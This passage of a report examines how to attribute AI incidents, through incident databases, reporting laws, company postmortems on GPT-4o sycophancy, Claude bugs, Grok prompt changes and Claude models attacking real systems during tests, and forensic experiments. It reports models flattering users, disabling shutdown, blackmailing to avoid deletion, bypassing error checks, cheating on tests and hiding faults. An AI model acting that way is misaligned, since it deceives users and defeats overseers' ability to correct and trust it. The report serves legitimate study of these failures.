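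Incidents are also hard to count. The OECD says its monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed six months after an injury could therefore look like a second injury. The AIID's editors try to prevent this by attaching later lawsuits and investigations to the original incident.

One entry can also cover a huge number of people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. But their estimate of the number of harmful conversations in those entries grew at least five-thousandfold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mostly because three of the 2025 entries covered groups of people instead of single cases.

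### Which comparisons survive

For attribution, it is probably most useful to compare an incident with earlier ones like it. Suppose the AIID contained three cases of chatbots giving dangerous advice about drug combinations, all widely reported before the company in the ibuprofen case launched its update. It would be harder to believe that the company's testers had never thought of the problem. This inference requires that the reports were public before the launch. An incident's date in the database doesn't establish that, because it is normally the date of the event, not of the first report, and an editor may add an old incident years later.

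A database can also give a rough minimum for the number of harms, because every real harm it records counts toward the true total. The AI Incident Database records allegations, so an analyst should check the underlying reports before relying even on this minimum.

Trends can be informative if the biases stay about the same. If a database captures 5% of harms in each of two years, the missing 95% does not affect the percentage change. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the growth in harm and the growth in use separately, then checking which is faster. They would give no answer if the highest value experts consider plausible for either figure is more than 100 times the lowest. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) measures use by the miles driven autonomously in California. It also adjusts for reporting delays and uses Google search trends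 to account for changes in public attention. Most chatbots have no equally good public measure of use.

Changes in the mix of incidents are harder to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and scams rose. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the share of failures would also fall if their number stayed constant while scams increased. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses June 2026 data in which 567 of 1,498 incidents involved malicious actors and 314 were in the category for AI safety problems, failures and limitations.

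None of these comparisons can test for commercial pressure. A researcher might find more incidents after launches that came just before a rival's, but those launches may also have attracted more users and journalists.

### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reports could fix some of these problems, because companies would have to report incidents that no journalist had heard of. The main laws apply to different companies and different harms:

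| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authorities |
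| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
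| New York's RAISE Act, for large frontier developers | The same as California | 72 hours | A state oversight office |

Not all of these duties apply yet. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, while the RAISE Act starts in 2027. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. In November, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid reporting.

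The EU asks companies more about the causes of incidents than California does. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies use the European Commission's reporting template to describe what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and give definite root causes in the final report. For general-purpose models, companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice are also expected to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including any failure of safeguards. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company must tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. California's SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

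A company could answer all of these questions honestly without mentioning its launch schedule. For example, "Training rewarded reassuring answers" would adequately answer a question about the likely cause. A regulator may be able to demand more, but only if it suspects there is more to find.

Outsiders will mostly not see the answers, because none of these laws requires companies to publish their incident reports. California will publish annual summaries from 2027, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so they can't help explain a particular incident. A root cause analysis written for a regulator may well be more reliable than a public postmortem, since lying to a regulator is riskier, but a journalist can't use it if it stays confidential.

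In the ibuprofen case, the company would probably have to report the man's hospitalisation to the EU AI Office if it happened in Europe and the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk. In California the company would not have to report it, because one man's bleeding is not a catastrophic risk and nobody stole or lost control of the model. If he had thrown the pills away, neither law would require a report.

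## What companies disclose in their own postmortems

If no law requires a company to report an incident, its postmortem may be the only public account of the launch from insiders. The format comes from software engineering, where teams write postmortems to avoid repeating outages.

### Blameless postmortems

Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends blameless postmortems, whose writers assume that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had", then try to find out why that information was wrong or incomplete.

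The main benefit of not punishing engineers for mistakes is that they talk about them. According to Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, which describes how an online marketplace handles mistakes, engineers who expect punishment have a reason to leave out details. Managers then know less about how the work gets done, and the same failure becomes more likely. At Etsy, an engineer whose action contributed to an outage can explain what they did, expected and assumed without fear of punishment, which is a very good way to find out why someone typed the wrong command.

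A postmortem that assumes good intentions is less useful for explaining a launch decision. Outside analysts want to know whether revenue or a deadline changed the decision, and a writer who starts from that assumption may never ask.

A postmortem can describe motives without blaming anyone, though. Elezea's *What if everybody did everything right?* (2024) quotes the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, who suggests assuming that people made the best decision they could given their information and "the constraints and incentives that were imposed upon them". In the version of the ibuprofen case where a manager cut the medical test, a team following Hochstein's advice might mention the deadline without accusing the manager: "The manager dropped the test because we had two days left and the last three medical tests had found nothing."

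The company might then tell the public, "Our tests did not cover drug combinations," which is also true. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021) argues that public posts exist mainly to restore customers' confidence, and that staff in public relations, legal, marketing or finance often write, edit or approve them. The firm considers this reasonable for a business. According to the Stella Report, a study of how engineers cope with outages that the firm quotes in *The Multiple Audiences and Purposes of Post-Incident Reviews* (2018), organisations often ignore difficult internal issues or address them "by encoding social features as technical ones". In the example, the company describes a manager's deadline as a gap in test coverage.

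### OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls AI models sycophantic when they single-mindedly pursue human approval, often by flattering people or agreeing with them too much. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The post did not describe the tests OpenAI had run before the launch or how it had decided to go ahead. Someone who read only this post would reasonably conclude that the cause was a technical error in training.

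OpenAI published a second, much longer account on May 2. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had called the first post "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* he compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training fault in more detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

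A made-up example shows how changes that look fine separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. The total depends on the weights:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 65% | 35% | 6.95 | 6.4 |
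| 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

If one change moves the weights from the first row to the second, the honest answer still scores higher, so engineers testing that change alone see no problem. Two such changes together move the weights to the third row, where training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

The second account adds that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The tests that OpenAI did run generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update.

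That A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had partly trained the model to win users' approval and then checked whether users approved, so the same training that made the model flattering could also help it pass easily.

Only an informal check picked up a possible problem. OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh this vague complaint against good test results. It launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

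This is unusually candid for a public postmortem, since it describes a choice and admits it was a bad one. The GPT-4o case now looks a little like the version of the ibuprofen case where testers report failures and an executive releases the update anyway, although OpenAI's testers had only an impression to report. But the post gives no commercial reason for the launch and makes it seem that OpenAI trusted its users too much.

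### What insiders told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the *New York Times* in November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had approved some of the interviews, while other employees spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

The reporters found that engineers had made many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. One version, later called HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

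The second of those results matters for attribution because, by April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had joined the company to help develop products that would make money. He told the reporters that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial at the time. In its own postmortem, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things that its A/B tests measure, but didn't explain which patterns or how much they counted.

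The reporters also described a more specific warning than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. The channel's early dated messages would probably show whether it did.

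Other details make the missing test harder to excuse. In March, Sam Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into them. OpenAI also had a precedent for such a test, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The *Times* report describes a plausible way that commercial pressure could have influenced the launch. OpenAI wanted people to return to ChatGPT, HH made them return more often, and the company released HH despite its own testers' objections.

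### What the reporting leaves unproved

Users liked HH's answers better and also returned to it more often. If the people who approved the launch had never looked at return rates, they would still have seen good test scores, favourable ratings and a complaint that the model felt off, and they might well have launched it anyway. In that case, commercial pressure would not be a but-for cause of the decision.

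The A/B results for the other candidates would help show whether commercial pressure influenced the choice of HH. The case for it would be strong if users had rated another version nearly as highly, that version hadn't worried the Model Behavior team, and HH beat it mainly on return rates. If users rated HH far higher than the others, the return rate may have made no difference to the choice.

The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes" but do not say who made the decision or quote a message giving the reason. They also do not mention a launch deadline in April.

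Their best evidence of competitive pressure is from October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Like the Boeing pilot's messages from 2017, the declaration and memo came too late to explain the decision in question. Google and Anthropic were also taking market share from OpenAI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Low (2025) reposted, but that competition came too late as well.

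*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes the *Journal* as saying that GPT-4o learned from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that OpenAI trained heavily on such signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. This suggests that the training made the model more popular without making it much more capable. But popularity isn't only a commercial goal, because people also prefer clear, useful answers. OpenAI's spokesperson similarly told the *Times* that return rates show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

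There is better evidence that commercial goals influenced what OpenAI measured than that they influenced the April decision. A company that treats users returning daily as a sign of success will tend to read a high return rate as good news, even if no executive overrules anyone at launch for the sake of revenue.

The postmortem is also about a version that was in use for only a few days. OpenAI wrote that users now had an earlier version "with more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, the version from late March, and Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

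The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was available too briefly to explain more than a few of these cases. To explain the rest, an analyst should examine the decisions to release GG in March and return to it in April at least as closely as the release of HH. OpenAI's postmortem describes the return to GG, but it doesn't explain why the company chose GG over an older version or discuss the decision to release it in March.

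When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were in revolt, partly because they found its replacement cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. The backlash makes OpenAI's account of the A/B test more believable, since many people clearly liked an agreeable chatbot.

### Bugs and trade-offs in Claude

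In August and September 2025, users complained that the quality of Claude's answers had dropped. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's own account, attributes the drop to three infrastructure bugs. The obvious commercial explanation was that Anthropic had weakened the model to save computing power, but the postmortem denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

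The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different version of the service. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but this rose to as much as 16% after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers. A user who reached the wrong server once would probably reach it again, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in the code that picks each next word from those the model gives the highest probabilities. Parts of this code used numbers of different precision and could produce different results for which word was most likely, so the code sometimes left that word out. In August, engineers removed an earlier workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the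 same code.

Technical error is a well-supported explanation here because it leads to specific predictions. Saving computing power at busy times would not explain why Thai characters appeared in English text or why the problem kept affecting the same users. Users could check their saved conversations for both. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google could also compare their results with those of other customers, because Anthropic said that the second and third bugs did not affect those services.

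*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, provides a further check on the postmortem. On September 12, five days before the postmortem, Anthropic posted that one of the issues also affected its Opus 3 model. The postmortem gives the same date for the Opus 3 fix. Anthropic wrote both records, but it would have had to plan any false story in advance.

McAllister also reports that Anthropic's tests missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problem. The account is less certain in places. For example, engineers could not reproduce the third bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Finding three bugs also doesn't prove that a company never lowers quality to save money.

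Cost and speed still had a role. The third bug involved a shortcut that Anthropic used because it was faster and later replaced with a slightly slower method. But nobody seems to have knowingly accepted a serious loss of quality for the sake of speed, so this doesn't meet the definition of commercial pressure.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced new complaints about the company's coding product to three changes. With one, Anthropic knowingly accepted a small loss of quality. Another was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed weeks of internal testing but lowered scores by 3% in a broader test that Anthropic ran later.

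The third was deliberate. In March, Anthropic had reduced how long the model thought by default, although its own tests showed slightly worse results. It said this made answers much faster and helped users stay within their usage limits. Less thinking presumably also saves Anthropic money, but the company doesn't say in the post whether that influenced the decision. In the same post, it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. An outsider could reasonably object that lowering the default comes close to that, although Anthropic told users about the change and they could reverse it.

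InfoQ (2026) reports that one user blamed the coding product's instructions, including one to be "short and concise", and found a workaround that improved the output. InfoQ takes this as validation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is fairly weak because it comes from one person and concerns only one of the three changes.

### xAI's "unauthorised" changes

In May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt on May 14. In the statement, which IT-Online reproduces, xAI says the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy, but doesn't name the person or give a motive.

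The technical part of the explanation is easy to believe, because a changed instruction would explain why the behaviour started suddenly. But "unauthorised" could mean that an employee acted alone, or that a manager wanted the change and skipped the required review. An outsider would need the decision record to tell which.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's behaviour twice in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI first gave this explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. In the May incident, xAI acknowledged that whoever changed the prompt had got around its review process, so weak controls probably contributed, whatever the person's motive was. Neither explanation is evidence for or against commercial pressure.

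xAI promised extra checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's prompts on the website GitHub. Publishing them helps, because outsiders can see which instructions xAI says it is using. They still can't confirm that Grok is running on exactly those instructions. xAI also left a related question open that month. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

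### Anthropic's second look at its 2026 incidents

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At that stage, the company considered them closer to operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of a simulation.

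In September the company withdrew that explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

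The best evidence for the new explanation comes from an experiment in which researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident and edited the information it saw. If the model had attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. These signs made it more likely to mention possible harm, but they didn't meaningfully change what it did unless they were unambiguous, in which case it stopped attacking.

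The cause varied between incidents. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that it lacked permission, it attacked much less often.

Both faults count as technical errors, one in the infrastructure and one in the model. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet, so the misconfiguration passes the but-for test. The company could truthfully have reported only that cause, as it nearly did in July, but engineers would then have fixed the network and left the model unchanged.

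Anthropic also reported that it had never run an evaluation with a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. It found no single root cause in training for the biased reasoning. Its summary doesn't explain who should have checked that the tests were offline, or whether a tight schedule affected those checks, so it's unclear whether commercial pressure contributed.

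Anthropic's interests are less straightforward here than is usual in a postmortem. Admitting that a model behaved recklessly is bad publicity, but the company also used the incidents to argue for pacing the development of frontier AI, a policy it already supported. It published the transcript of the most serious incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation. METR had also agreed to investigate independently.

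The first account also omitted an incident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts before publishing, but the search missed some, and the fourth incident was discovered only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It blamed the weaknesses of its early work partly on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a good reason to treat any postmortem from the first few days as provisional.

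### How to read a postmortem

An outsider can get more out of a postmortem by reading it with a few specific questions in mind. Here is how that works for OpenAI's account of May 2, 2025:

1. **List the decisions,** including those that the writer presents as background. OpenAI discusses the launch decision openly. But somebody also decided to add the signal based on users' ratings, to launch without a sycophancy test, and to return to the March version instead of an older one.
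2. **Write down who made each decision.** OpenAI uses "we" for nearly everyone, so a reader can't tell whether the people who heard the testers' concerns were the same people who approved the launch. The *Times* reported that Turley oversaw the update, but not who gave the final approval.
3. **Note which tests the company names,** what they could detect, and whether a bad result could stop a launch. OpenAI's safety tests could, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress. So even if OpenAI had run a sycophancy test, a bad result might not have delayed the update.
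4. **Look for missing dates.** OpenAI gives the day when the rollout began, the day when it ended, and the night when engineers made an emergency fix. All of these come after the decision to launch. It gives no dates for the A/B test, the testers' complaints or the decision itself, which are the ones an analyst would need to test for deadline pressure.
5. **Mark the claims that an outsider could check.** People with saved conversations could confirm that the model flattered them, and could compare its answers before and after the withdrawal. OpenAI also wrote that it did not proactively announce the update, whereas Altman posted about it on the day of its release. (OpenAI may have meant that it gave no advance notice.) Nobody outside could check the reward weights or what the testers said.

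Searching for the company's earlier incidents also helps because, as Adaptive Capacity Labs points out, public posts very rarely link to them. Someone who read only xAI's May statement might not know about the February incident.

Analysts can then ask the company about the gaps. For example, a journalist could ask OpenAI when the A/B test ended, whether anyone had already set a launch date, and how the other candidates scored. A refusal to answer would be only weak evidence, but a former employee could confirm or contradict an answer that gave dates.

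## What outside experiments on a model can show

While a model is available, outsiders can test a postmortem's claims about how it behaves. In the ibuprofen case, an analyst with an ordinary account could start from the man's saved transcript.

### Reproducing the failure

The analyst first sends the man's exact messages to the updated chatbot in a new conversation. A single answer proves little, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. So the analyst repeats the conversation 200 times, then changes one condition and repeats it again. Suppose these are the results:

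| What the analyst tests | Dangerous answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Updated version, the man's exact messages | 60 of 200 (30%) | 24% to 37% |
| Updated version, without mentioning back pain | 56 of 200 (28%) | 22% to 35% |
| Updated version, adding "Are there any risks?" | 10 of 200 (5%) | 3% to 9% |
| Previous version, the man's exact messages | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0.3% to 4% |

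The confidence interval is roughly the range of true rates that fit the results. Mentioning the back pain makes no clear difference, but asking about risks prevents most of the bad answers. The previous version rarely gives bad answers, so something in the update probably introduced the fault. It could be the new model or a new system prompt, but someone using the app can't tell which because they can only test the whole product.

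The 30% rate also applies only to the one question tested. To estimate the rate for all users who ask about medicines, the analyst would need many questions, worded as real users word them.

Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If the analyst had stopped after 20 runs with six dangerous answers, the interval would have been 15% to 52%. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulated workplace scenarios 20 times per model. They warn that this is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.8 overrode its operators in 5 runs and Opus 4.5 in 8. The intervals are about 11% to 47% and 22% to 61%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

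Comparing versions on a fixed set of questions also finds only differences that somebody thought to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to search for unexpected differences. In one approach, a language model describes in plain English how two versions differ. For the chatbot, this might reveal that the updated version also reassures people about chest pain, which would suggest a general problem with its training rather than a missing fact about warfarin.

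### Mistake or misalignment

When an agent does something alarming, investigators may also need to know whether it knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. Model forensics is the follow-up study that tries to find out. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers in the field, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough if the model was only trying to make a program faster, but a model that was evading oversight would probably get around the filter.

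The post distinguishes two kinds of technical error. A bad action is misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

The post lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. In one case, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to let themselves be shut down. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a prompt telling it to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour has a benign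 explanation.

The team's 2026 paper, *Model Incrimination*, investigates worrying behaviour in six simulated settings. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to find possible explanations. They then test each explanation by changing the prompt or the setting. Since nobody can look up the true cause, they rely on agreement between independent experiments.

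One case concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Researchers asked it to add an automatic error check to some software and then save a file. The software already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could fix them all or violate its instructions by working around the check, which it did in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks about how much work the fixes would be. The researchers tested three predictions:

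- If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should take the workaround less often when there were fewer errors. It did, and the rate fell smoothly.
- If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that another person in the same position need not fix the errors. It never did.
- If Kimi knew the developer would disapprove, it might try to hide the workaround. The researchers let it choose how broadly someone would review its work, but it didn't choose a narrow review more often after cheating.

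The paper concluded that Kimi did tend to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The last test is the weakest, because Kimi might have suspected it was being tested, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. The paper also found that reward hacking (exploiting the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task) was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

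Changing one condition at a time can miss a cause. In *Why did my model do that?*, an earlier write-up by the same team, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's pitch to investors and found a legal document showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi warned the investors in 65% of runs, but never when the document contained nothing troubling. Removing only the ethical concerns reduced the rate to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several concerns together.

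Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it reduced the rate from 18% to 13% once other concerns were removed. This is the same problem that backup causes create for the but-for test.

### Measuring what models tend to do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure such influences across many models. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used 11 simulated settings in which a model could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting it down. The study varied 12 conditions randomly and independently, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

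Six of the conditions were "strategic", meaning they would matter if a model was protecting its own goals, such as whether the humans' goals conflicted with the model's. The other six included the date and the wording of instructions. The team measured effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

Each group of conditions explained about half of the changes in behaviour that the conditions accounted for, though that split depends partly on which conditions the team chose. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that goal conflict multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by roughly 1.5. Whether the bad action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences.

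The study can't show why a condition matters. Some Claude models were much less likely to send a requested email when their goals conflicted with the user's. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might be harmless, since the models often asked for clarification first.

Bad behaviour was so rare at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust the settings until it appeared. Doing this can mislead an analyst who is reproducing an incident. Suppose an analyst tries 40 wordings of the ibuprofen question, 20 times each, and picks the one with the most dangerous answers. That wording's score is probably partly luck, so almost any change to it will seem to reduce the dangerous answers. The analyst should run the chosen wording again and use only the new results for comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations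 of conditions.

### What each level of access allows

Most outsiders can only send questions to a model, although they may be able to do much more if the model is open or they have legal rights of access. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

| Access | What an analyst could do in the ibuprofen case | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Repeat and vary the question, and compare the versions still available | The model may not admit to a tendency when asked |
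| Written reasoning | Look for remarks such as "the user wants reassurance" | The remarks may not have caused the answer |
| Weights | Keep a copy that the company can't change, and examine its internal activity | Internal signals can be ambiguous |
| Earlier checkpoints | Find the training stage where the fault appeared | One stage may include many changes |
| Training data and the means to retrain | Remove the users' ratings and see if the fault disappears | Other data may teach the same behaviour |

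Asking a model about its faults is a poor substitute for testing it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and trained them not to confess when asked. Few developers would deliberately train a model to hide its faults, but models without such training also describe themselves inaccurately. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in only two of 200 written dilemmas. Given a real coding task and a test that contradicted the task, it cheated in all 120 attempts and never explained the conflict. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 attempts, but in 70 of those it explained the problem and asked for a corrected test.

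Written reasoning can reveal that a model noticed a problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted optional shortcuts. In 681 runs, two AI judges agreed that the agent had exploited a shortcut. In 404 of those runs (59%), the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned the method in its reasoning. In the rest, the agents may have noticed the problem without writing it down.

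A model's reasoning is a less reliable explanation of its behavior. In the Myanmar case, Kimi K2.5's reasoning included many motives at once. The ethical motive wasn't the most frequent, even though removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

Analysts can test for a training fault much more directly when they have checkpoints and training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints. After a training stage that used pairs of answers, one marked as better, the model began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. For example, it would write false information about a competitor when the request included a 50-word limit. The checkpoint from just before that stage refused such requests.

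The researchers used the model's internal activity to find the training pairs that had made it more likely to give harmful answers. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining from the earlier checkpoint reduced harmful answers by 63%. Many of the pairs seemed to have the wrong answer marked as better. Swapping the labels reduced harmful answers by 78%, and removing all the data generated by the four worst of 20 source models reduced them by 84%.

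This is a but-for test on training data. It could show whether users' ratings had taught the chatbot to give reassuring answers about ibuprofen, but outsiders could run it only if the company shared the data and checkpoints. Once the researchers had built the tool, finding the suspect pairs cost about $30 in computing, not including retraining.

Access to two versions also helps with rare faults. If a fault appears once in 1,000 answers, an analyst needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Another Goodfire technique exaggerates the difference between a model's word probabilities before and after an update, so that an analyst needs far fewer runs to see rare behaviour. This can show that a fault exists, but not how often users encounter it.

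### When the experiment differs from the incident

The model behind an incident may be changed or withdrawn before anyone investigates. OpenAI changed the system prompt of its sycophantic GPT-4o update late on a Sunday, the night before it began withdrawing the update. An outsider who tested it on Saturday and again on Monday would have tested two different systems under the same name. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* argues for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which version and settings produced a given behaviour. Without that record, a good answer today may mean only that the company has quietly fixed the fault.

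Incidents involving agents are harder to recreate than those in chats. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says investigators need at least the full transcript and copies of the files as they were at the time. Even then, the agent may have used live websites that have since changed. Another model could simulate the sites' responses, but that would be another difference from the original incident.

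A model may also act differently if it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier using the internal activity of six open-weight models could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers ran real work tasks through a simulated workplace, and models couldn't reliably distinguish these tasks from actual use. When asked, though, the models could recognise tests designed to tempt them into misbehaving.

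When a model suspects a test, it is hard to know which way that biases the results. In one of the ten cases in the forensics post, Gemini models recognised that they were being tested for a particular bad action and then deliberately did it. Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically in the Myanmar case whether or not it mentioned a possible test. This is probably less of a problem for the ibuprofen experiment, because a question typed into the public app looks like any other user's.

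### Would a cheap test have caught the fault?

Experiments can also show how easily the company could have found the fault. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice 30% of the time on each common drug combination, a test with ten such questions has a 97% chance of producing at least one bad answer. If the rate is one in 1,000, the same test has a 1% chance.

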